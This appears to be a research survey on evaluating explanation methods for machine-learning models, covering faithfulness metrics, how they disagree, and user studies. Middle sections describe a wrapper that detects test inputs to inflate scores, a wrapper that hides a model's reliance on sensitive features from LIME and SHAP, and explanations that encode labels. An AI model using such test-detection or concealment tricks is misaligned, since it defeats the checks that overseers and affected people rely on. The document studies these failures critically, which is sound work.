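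The remaining three metrics measure stability, and they ranked the methods differently again. Integrated gradients was the most stable method. SmoothGrad, which had also scored 1.000 for agreement with the right answer, was almost as unstable as random scores. The toolkit measures fairness by comparing the scores for different groups. On an income dataset, explanations from SHAP and gradient-times-input were noticeably more faithful for one sex than the other.

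Researchers still rely on metrics from this period. The eight prominent ones that Shanklin and colleagues analysed in 2026 all date from 2017 to 2022. Among the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 13 of 34 used informal sanity checks, 12 used quantitative metrics, and only four had run a user study. The metrics also cover just part of the field. Of the 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024, 18% dealt with feature attribution, compared with 31% on concept-based explanations, including SAEs, and 19% on mechanistic interpretability. Removing words or pixels can't directly test whether an SAE feature is labelled correctly.

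### How two metrics can reverse a ranking

A small constructed example shows that metrics can disagree even without noise or programming errors. A text has three words, A, B and C, and the model's confidence given all three is 0.90. One explanation highlights only A and another only B.

| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Confidence on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
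| A | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

Comprehensiveness ranks A higher, while sufficiency ranks B higher. They disagree because of the third word, C, which raises the model's confidence from 0.50 to 0.80 when added to A, but only from 0.60 to 0.65 when added to B. So B is the better evidence by itself, but removing A lowers the model's confidence more, because A and C work well together.

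The two metrics couldn't disagree on a text of only two words. Deleting A would leave B alone, so both metrics would depend on the same two numbers. In longer texts, the highlighted words and the remaining words can combine in many ways, so the two rankings can differ.

Adding the two scores gives −0.15 for A and −0.20 for B, which puts A ahead. But that ranking depends on giving both metrics equal weight, and counting sufficiency three times as heavily would put B ahead.

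Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features in which each of three metrics has a different winner. Rescaled so that the model's output lies between 0 and 1, their figures are:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | −0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **−0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | −0.70 | **0.95** |

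Adding a feature never lowers the output of the model in this example, so the reversals don't depend on a strange model. They show that the metrics can disagree, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues argue that every metric of this kind fixes three things: which inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite their eight metrics in this form and prove that the rewritten versions rank explanations exactly as the originals do. The metrics above come out roughly as follows:

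| Metric | Inputs compared with the original | Response that counts in favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | Confidence falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Confidence stays high | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | The output changes as the scores predict | Average squared error |
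| Deletion | Images that lose their top pixels | Confidence is low | Average over the curve |
| Insertion | Blurred images that regain their top pixels | Confidence is high | Average over the curve |
| PGI | Inputs with noise on the top features | Confidence moves | Average over noise and cut-offs |
| PGU | Inputs with noise on the other features | Confidence stays put | Average over noise and cut-offs |

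This scheme makes it easier to see how two metrics differ. A fall in confidence is a good result for both comprehensiveness and deletion, which differ mainly in how much they remove. PGI and PGU alter different features, and the response that is good for one is bad for the other. The scheme doesn't cover tests that retrain the model after removing features, because those change the model as well as its input.

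### Why do the metrics disagree?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement:

- **Rival concepts.** People may disagree about what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness.
- **An incomplete requirement.** People may share one concept of faithfulness that leaves some choices open, and each metric fills them in differently.
- **Measurement error.** The metrics may be imperfect measures of the same quantity, like thermometers that give different readings in the same room.

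What researchers should do depends on why the metrics disagree. They could look for the most accurate metric if the cause were measurement error, but would have to argue about what faithfulness means if the metrics reflected rival concepts. Shanklin and colleagues think the faithfulness requirement is incomplete, so people should choose the metric that fits how they use the explanation. They try this out on the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants.

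They reject rival concepts as the cause of the metrics' disagreement because all eight share the standard that an explanation is accurate if its claim about the model fits the model's outputs on the inputs compared. They also reject measurement error because their scheme reproduces each metric exactly. They conclude that the metrics define different quantities rather than estimate one quantity with different errors.

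Neither argument is decisive. The scheme admits only metrics that use the model's outputs on different inputs, so the eight were bound to share that standard. Shanklin and colleagues themselves mention a possible rival concept of faithfulness, in which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability might well prefer that concept, and a drop in confidence after deleting words wouldn't satisfy them. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to feature attribution and rationales.

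A metric with an exact formula can still have measurement error. We could write an exact formula for what a faulty thermometer displays, and the thermometer would still be faulty. Suppose we want to know whether a model relies on "great" in ordinary reviews. If its confidence falls partly because the review reads oddly with words missing, comprehensiveness will be misleading even when calculated correctly. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what replaces the removed features, may be a matter of measurement in some settings.

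Their best argument holds even without the scheme. We can judge whether an explanation is accurate only if we know what it means, and highlighting a word has no definite meaning. It could mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. In the three-word example, the model does depend more on A, and B does give more support by itself. Both metrics are therefore right, and we can't say which explanation is more faithful until we decide what the highlighting means. This convincingly explains why comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict, but other disagreements between metrics may have other causes.

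### Testing the metrics themselves

Studies of reliability suggest that measurement problems play a large part too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners and questionnaires give consistent results. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs with four heatmap methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the network.

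One metric is the average fall in the model's confidence as pixels are changed step by step. When the researchers changed the most important pixels first, gradient-times-input ranked first if they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first if they used random colours. Both versions tested the same claim, and people reading a heatmap don't have a replacement colour in mind, so this change in ranking looks much more like a measurement problem than a difference in meaning.

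Changing the *least* important pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over those with an average colour removes little information, so it did well without any access to the model. Some reversal is unsurprising, because starting with the most important pixels tests whether those pixels matter, while starting with the least important tests whether those don't. But a metric that scores an edge detector above real explanations is a poor test of either.

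Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means a random order. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. These low values don't prove that the metrics are unreliable, because one method may really be better on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of ships. But they do mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to whether to trust its heatmap for a particular image.

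The metrics also agreed poorly about which images a method had explained well. A metric that changes one pixel at a time correlated only 0.00 to 0.34 with the step-by-step metric, depending on the explanation method. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and say their results show only that metrics *can* be unreliable. They advise people to repeat the checks on their own models and use several metrics.

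Chan and colleagues found similar conflicts in text. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked best of four by the share of words one must delete before the label flips, but worst by sufficiency.

To find out which metrics to trust, they measured how often each one rates a real explanation above random scores. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two models. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

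| Metric | BERT | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Rise in confidence as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Match between scores and single-word deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric did so badly because deleting one word rarely flips the label, so most pairs end in a tie. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and needed only five extra runs of the model per text, while two of the others needed 87 on average. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

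The test assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. That is probably true on average, but it may not hold for every method, because some heatmap methods give much the same result for an untrained network as for a trained one. Where the assumption fails, the test gives a lower score to a metric that correctly rates the real explanations no higher than the random ones. The test may also favour metrics that delete words, because two of the explanation methods, including LIME, find important words by deleting them.

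More importantly, researchers want metrics to rank serious methods against each other, which is harder than telling those methods apart from random scores. The two metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend gave conflicting results for attention and gradients on five of ERASER's datasets, so two metrics can both be good at detecting random scores and still disagree about the methods people use.

Chan and colleagues suggest that future studies test metrics on simple models such as linear regression, where the right explanation is known. OpenXAI's results show that researchers would still have to decide whether the right explanation is the model's coefficients or each feature's contribution to the prediction.

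## Can a method score well without explaining any better?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best in Chan and colleagues' comparison of metrics, so they are natural candidates for shared targets for the field. Hsia and colleagues tested what happens when someone optimizes for these metrics as hard as possible. With attention as the explanation method, they raised a film-review classifier's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its predictions on ordinary reviews.

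### Texts that nobody would write

Both metrics have a weakness because they run the model on texts with words missing. If we delete "like" and "great" from the film review, the model receives "I this movie. The acting is." It probably saw nothing similar in training. Its confidence may fall because the deleted words mattered or because the remaining text is strange, and we can't tell which from the score.

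*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which a model classifies the sentiment of single words and the test replaces the word with a placeholder for missing text. The model never saw the placeholder in training, so its output depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Every explanation's score then depends on those accidents too, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

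Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for images. Their ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

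### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness with a wrapper, a program that sits between the input and the classifier. It contains a detector, a second network that they trained to tell whole reviews from the fragments that the metrics use. The wrapper then works as follows:

1. If the input is a whole review, the original classifier handles it as usual.
2. If the input is only the highlighted words from a review with a certain label, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in that label.
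3. If the input is a review without its highlighted words, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

For the review that the classifier labels positive with 0.7 confidence, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 (0.7 − 0), and sufficiency becomes 0.3 (1 − 0.7). Their sum is 1, the highest possible.

In the experiments, each explanation method highlighted the 10% of words with the highest scores. The results on film reviews were:

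| Method | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Sufficiency | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 out of 100 with and without the wrapper. Sufficiency had little room to rise, because the original classifier's confidence already averaged 85.8% on the highlighted words alone. Its confidence without those words was still 77.7%, which left much more room to raise comprehensiveness.

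The wrapper scores below the maximum when the detector makes mistakes. On film reviews, the detector's accuracy ranged from 85.0% for random words to 93.7% for LIME. On BoolQ, the benchmark's yes-or-no questions, its accuracy reached 99.8% for LIME, and the sum of the two scores rose from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

Random highlighting, which uses no information about the model, scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. In the published table, the four scores for random words are the same on BoolQ as on film reviews, so one set may be a copying error. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the wrapper can inflate the score whichever words the explanation highlights.

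Hsia and colleagues say that the wrapped models "typically" give the same explanations as the originals. This is straightforward for attention, which comes from the model's processing of the whole review. It is less certain for LIME, which runs the model on damaged copies of the review. The detector could misclassify some of these copies as test inputs, which could change LIME's explanation.

The metric is accurate in that the wrapped model does lose confidence when the highlighted words are removed, but this happens only on texts that nobody would ask it to classify. The wrapper works like the software in some diesel cars that reduced emissions only during official tests, so that accurate measurements gave little information about how the cars ran on the road.

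The same weakness can also make an explanation misleading. Hsia and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built a wrapper that kept LIME and SHAP from detecting a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. A bank could use such a wrapper to hide its model's reliance on age.

### Explanations that encode the answer

EVAL-X, the second set of metrics that Hsia and colleagues tested, addresses a different way to score well. In systems like the one by Lei and colleagues, one network selects words and another predicts the label from them. If researchers train the two together, the first network can learn to encode the label in what it selects. For example, it might read a whole review and then highlight a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The second network would predict the label perfectly, but the highlighted punctuation would explain nothing.

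*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports such a code in a published method called L2X. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, L2X selected one pixel per image, and its second network still identified the digit 96.0% of the time.

EVAL-X checks the selected pixels with a separate evaluator network. The evaluator trains on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. It never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the selector's code. Given L2X's single pixels, the evaluator identified only 11.4% of the digits, about as many as by guessing. It identified 86.7% from the selections of REAL-X, a method Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoding.

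A wrapper around the original classifier can't affect these scores, because the evaluator is a different network. For the same reason, Hase and colleagues object that the scores may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the original classifier.

Hsia and colleagues found a simple way to score well on EVAL-X too. For each word in the training reviews, they divided how often it appears under one label by how often it appears under the other. If "superb" appeared in 6% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones (invented figures), its ratio for the positive label would be 6. In each new review, they highlighted the ten words with the highest ratios for the label the classifier chose. This procedure uses the classifier's label but no information about how the classifier reached it.

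The evaluator predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time from those ten words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on whole reviews. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10 points as a sign of encoding, so these explanations passed. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%.

The ten-word result only just passed. It is an average over five evaluators, with a spread of about 5 points. Explanations of one or five words would have failed, at 61.5% and 77.6%. But anyone with access to the evaluator can do much better by searching the review for a single word that the evaluator labels as desired. When they had no access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their votes to choose the words, which worked with about 50 words or more.

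Highlighting "superb" in a positive review is also less arbitrary than highlighting a full stop, because "superb" is evidence that the review is positive. The ten-word result therefore shows mainly that EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words support the label. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that Jethani and colleagues cared more about justifying the label than explaining the model. A justification can score well on EVAL-X even if it is unrelated to how the classifier made its prediction.

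Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) replied with a formal definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if the *choice* of words reveals something about the label that the words themselves don't. They prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label. But explanations restricted to a few words often can't reach that score, and among explanations that fall short, one that encodes the label can score higher than one that doesn't.

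Their own metric, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of words. They tested it on explanations by the language model Llama 3. One text reads "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and then either confirms this or tells the reader to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 highlighted only "hollow" in the first version and only "resplendent" in the second. It usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective described the film, although they had prompted it to include every word it relied on. These explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 a method would get by guessing between the two labels.

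STRIPE-X depends on accurate estimates of how much the choice of words reveals. A large penalty can give bad scores to explanations that don't use encoding when those estimates are wrong, and a small penalty can miss encoding. Puli and colleagues set the penalty weight to 20 because it separated encoding from non-encoding explanations in cases where they already knew which was which. They tested the metric on codes they had constructed and on existing methods, but not on explanations designed to raise the STRIPE-X score.

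### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to address the problem of unnatural inputs. Researchers use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and train a new network on the altered images. If the explanations identified the informative pixels, the new network should perform badly.

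They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative features last. With retraining, accuracy under that ranking stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone. On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work without retraining, but did no better than random rankings with retraining.

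The wrapper also fails under ROAR, which discards the wrapped model and trains a new one. But Hsia and colleagues object that the new network isn't the model people wanted to explain. Suppose the film classifier relies entirely on "great". If we delete that word from every review, a new classifier may learn to rely on "like" and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ. They remove several proportions of the pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant information is gone.

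Retraining doesn't prevent encoding either. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new network can learn a code from the pattern of missing features. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, Puli and colleagues found that ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that researchers can improve ROAR scores just by blurring their heatmaps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later version of ROAR.

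Blurring probably helps because it makes the test remove solid areas rather than scattered pixels, whose neighbours contain much the same information. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels at random from photographs of birds, and a retrained network was still right 71% of the time. When they removed half of each picture as one random block, accuracy fell to 28%. Neither procedure used the model to choose which pixels to remove. Some of the improvements from blurring were small, and the result may not apply to text.

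### Training on damaged texts

Hase and colleagues instead change the original model's training. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, so that the model has seen the kind of text that the metrics use. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

Comprehensiveness scores were lower, sometimes by a lot, for models that had trained on damaged texts. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each text and kept the one that scored best. The average comprehensiveness of these selections was 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on damaged texts. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1 when the text is unfamiliar.

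With this repair in place, Hase and colleagues openly optimise the metrics. Their search starts from random selections of words, makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. On the repaired BoolQ models, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.48, compared with 0.36 for LIME with a similar amount of computation. The higher score indicates a better explanation only if the repaired metric measures the right thing.

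Hsia and colleagues doubt that the repair is enough, arguing that removing one glaring flaw doesn't give a positive reason to think a metric is useful. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that evidence of a metric's reliability doesn't show that it expresses the right requirement. The repair also wouldn't stop a wrapper built to game the metric. A few highlighted words look very different from a full review, so a detector could still tell the two apart even if the model had been trained on both.

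The idea is still in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), on models built to be interpretable from the start, accepts a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked text during training.

### Newer metrics

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas. It trains a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts missing. The test then removes a random portion of the highlighted features, never more than the copy learned to handle. The extra training is the same for every explanation method, so the copy can't learn a particular method's code.

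To compare metrics, they took good explanations and mixed in more and more noise, which gave them a known ranking from best to worst. On one set of photographs with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM, the results for removing highlighted features were as follows, where 1 means the right order and −1 the reverse:

| Metric | Agreement with the right order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.81 |
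| ROAR | −0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 |

Both older metrics ranked the noisiest heatmaps near the top. In the opposite test, which keeps the highlighted features and removes the rest, all three metrics ranked them correctly. Ordinary removal also ranked explanations correctly on a dataset of short texts, so the plain metrics don't always fail.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity against noise rather than deliberate gaming. A metric that detects noise may still give a high score to an explanation designed to exploit the metric.

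These repairs have not replaced the original metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the ways to measure faithfulness. It also describes a metric that checks whether the scores for all the features add up to the total change in the model's output. Some methods, such as SHAP, pass this check by design.

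### Would honest researchers be misled?

Hsia and colleagues set out to inflate the scores, and few researchers would attach a wrapper to their model and present the result as a better explanation. A benchmark could also forbid wrappers, or supply a fixed model so that competitors submit only explanations. A metric that can be gamed may still rank honest entries well. Without the wrapper, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.38 on film reviews and random words had 0.01, so the metric did provide some information.

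But several of the failures above involved no cheating. L2X was meant to give useful explanations, and ordinary training produced a code anyway. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, even REAL-X's selections matched a known encoding on at least 80% of the simulated examples and on all the images of cats and dogs. Researchers who blur a heatmap to make it easier to read may see its ROAR score improve and conclude that they have found a better method.

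Comprehensiveness could also mislead honest researchers when they choose between models. If they pick the classifier with the highest score, they may get one that handles missing words badly. Hase and colleagues' ordinary models scored higher than the repaired ones for this reason.

The danger therefore depends on how freely researchers can optimise for the score. The wrapper experiment is only weak evidence against using comprehensiveness to compare a few existing methods on a fixed model, but it is much stronger evidence against training models or explanation methods to maximise the score, because training can find a shortcut that nobody intended. A common benchmark would encourage this kind of optimisation, so a metric that works well enough for occasional comparisons may fail once the whole field adopts it as a target.

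## Do good scores mean that people are helped?

Even a metric that nobody could game would only describe how an explanation relates to a model. For most purposes, someone still has to read the explanation and do something with it, such as catch a mistake or contest a refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of testing by how close they come to that use. For the loan model, they might look like this:

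| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts on a real task | Loan officers decide on applications, and researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch |
| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | Volunteers read explanations and predict what the model will decide |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program calculates comprehensiveness |

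Doshi-Velez and Kim think formal scores are most appropriate for kinds of explanation that people have already tested. They also accept such scores when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

Tests that use formal scores or simplified tasks are useful only if their results carry over to tests with real users doing real tasks. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which formal scores can stand in for which real applications, and which features of a real task a simplified one has to keep. Researchers who rank methods by comprehensiveness and recommend the top one to users are assuming that a better score means more help.

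### How often researchers check

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128 reported some kind of study with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

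The true share is almost certainly higher. The search missed studies that a paper mentions only in its main text, and its list of phrases left out "user study", a very common name for them. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the 617 conference papers they surveyed. These figures are probably closer to the truth for machine learning conferences, but they are still low.

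Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others simply asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one.

### Can people predict the model?

A common simplified task measures simulatability, or how well someone can predict a model's outputs. The idea is that people who understand a model should know what it will do in a new case.

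Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed such a test to isolate the effect of the explanations. Their 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with a model that classified film reviews or one that predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The main test had four steps:

1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
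2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicted the new cases again.

The new cases had no explanations, because an explanation can give away the output. The researchers balanced cases that the model got right with cases that it got wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true label. Before seeing explanations, the students predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly on film reviews and 70.7% on the income data. The table shows how many percentage points they gained afterwards. It combines this test with a counterfactual version, in which students saw an explained example and predicted the output after a change to it.

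| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** |
| Anchors (rules that nearly fix the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototypes (the most similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, the only significant gain was 9.5 points for prototypes in the counterfactual version. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so several methods may still help moderately.

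LIME had the best comprehensiveness score on film reviews in the comparisons by DeYoung and colleagues and by Hsia and colleagues, but it added only one point here. Those comparisons used different classifiers, so this is only a hint that the score doesn't predict whether an explanation helps people.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more correct explanations help people understand a model better. They gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The participants classified artificial time series, so they couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. Some differences in correctness did not affect how well people understood the model. The researchers set correctness exactly, whereas metrics such as comprehensiveness only estimate it, so the link between those metrics and understanding may be weaker still.

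### Do explanations improve decisions?

A loan officer has to make good decisions, and predicting the model's output is at most a means to that. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using the same 24 photographs of meals for both. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a meal's fat content to be above a given level. In the other, 102 people made that judgement themselves, most of them with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

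| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in performance between the two explanations on the prediction test. When people made decisions, they were better at catching the AI's errors if the explanation showed similar meals, but they preferred the one that listed ingredients. The researchers suggest that people have to study the explanation to do the prediction test, but can ignore it and follow the AI's advice when making decisions.

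Explanations did seem to help overall. People made 74% of decisions correctly with explanations, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 46% without the AI. But the gain from explanations is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people had advice without explanations. The people with explanations also did no better than the AI would have done alone.

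More recent work suggests that people often barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. For each of 15 cases, they made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. This shows that the suggestions helped, but not that the explanations did, because the figures include 72 people who received no explanations.

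When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. An ideal explanation would widen that gap, but written explanations mostly made people without AI experience more likely to follow the AI. They switched 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a problem for oversight, because people who don't read an explanation can't use it to catch an error they share with the model. The researchers had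 planned to study other questions and decided to examine inattention after noticing it, so their subgroup figures are only suggestive.

Explanations help people more in some tasks than in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that all three kinds of explanation made people better at spotting deceptive texts. In sentiment classification, people improved little because the explanations contained little useful information that they didn't already have. Film reviews are therefore poorly suited to testing whether explanations help people, though convenient for studying faithfulness, since most readers can already tell whether a review is positive.

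### Liking an explanation

Asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than measuring their decisions, but Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped them. The combined explanations were among the best rated but brought no clear improvement. Practitioners can also misjudge how much an explanation helps them. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which enthusiastic practitioners had misunderstood their explanations.

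Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whether or not it is correct. A study that compares a new explanation with none therefore proves little. To see whether the content matters, researchers could include a deliberately bad explanation, as drug trials include a placebo. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias.

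Formal scores don't predict people's ratings well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) finds only weak correlations between common metrics and people's judgements of counterfactual explanations. Combining several metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of those judgements, and adding more metrics often made the predictions worse. This is evidence against using the metrics to predict satisfaction. It is weaker evidence that they fail to predict whether explanations help people, because the ratings may be a poor measure of help.

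*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results often differed across trust, usability, understanding and performance. So a good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

### Models in place of people

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers have tried replacing participants with AI models. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains a "student" model to predict another model's outputs and measures how much explanations improve the student's predictions. The paper cites Pruthi and colleagues (2022) for the idea that such a model can stand in for human understanding.

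In this version, the student also receives explanations for the new cases it has to predict. A method can then score well by encoding the answer in its explanations, the flaw Jethani and colleagues found in L2X. The student can learn such a code, but a person reading the highlights learns nothing about the model's reasons.

Language models can take the prediction test without special training, but their prior knowledge can raise their scores. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, so always predicting the true label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes.

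Explanations then added little. In a task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another only contrasted it with words such as "professor" and "faculty". The average score was 0.712 with either method.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that revealed only that Class_0 was "surgeon". It beat every real method they tested, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

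In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) make prior knowledge less useful by explaining three AI players of a survival game, each trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a player's behaviour and derives five predictions from it, such as what the player would do if it had no iron. The researchers then set up those conditions in the game and run the player. The score is the share of predictions that come true, so it doesn't depend on whether the explanation sounds right.

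Explanations that language models wrote without a step for checking claims scored 0.96 to 0.99 for fluency, but only 0.14 to 0.18 for correct predictions. When the system tested its claims on the player before writing its final explanation, the prediction score rose to 0.46. Asking the system to reflect on its draft without running these tests brought no improvement.

The benchmark comes closer than most to meeting Hsia and colleagues' condition that raising the score should require real improvement, because the explanation has to imply correct predictions. But each explanation determines its own test, so one that makes a few safe claims may get easier questions. Kim and colleagues also report that they did no study with people, so the higher score doesn't show that a person would understand the player better.

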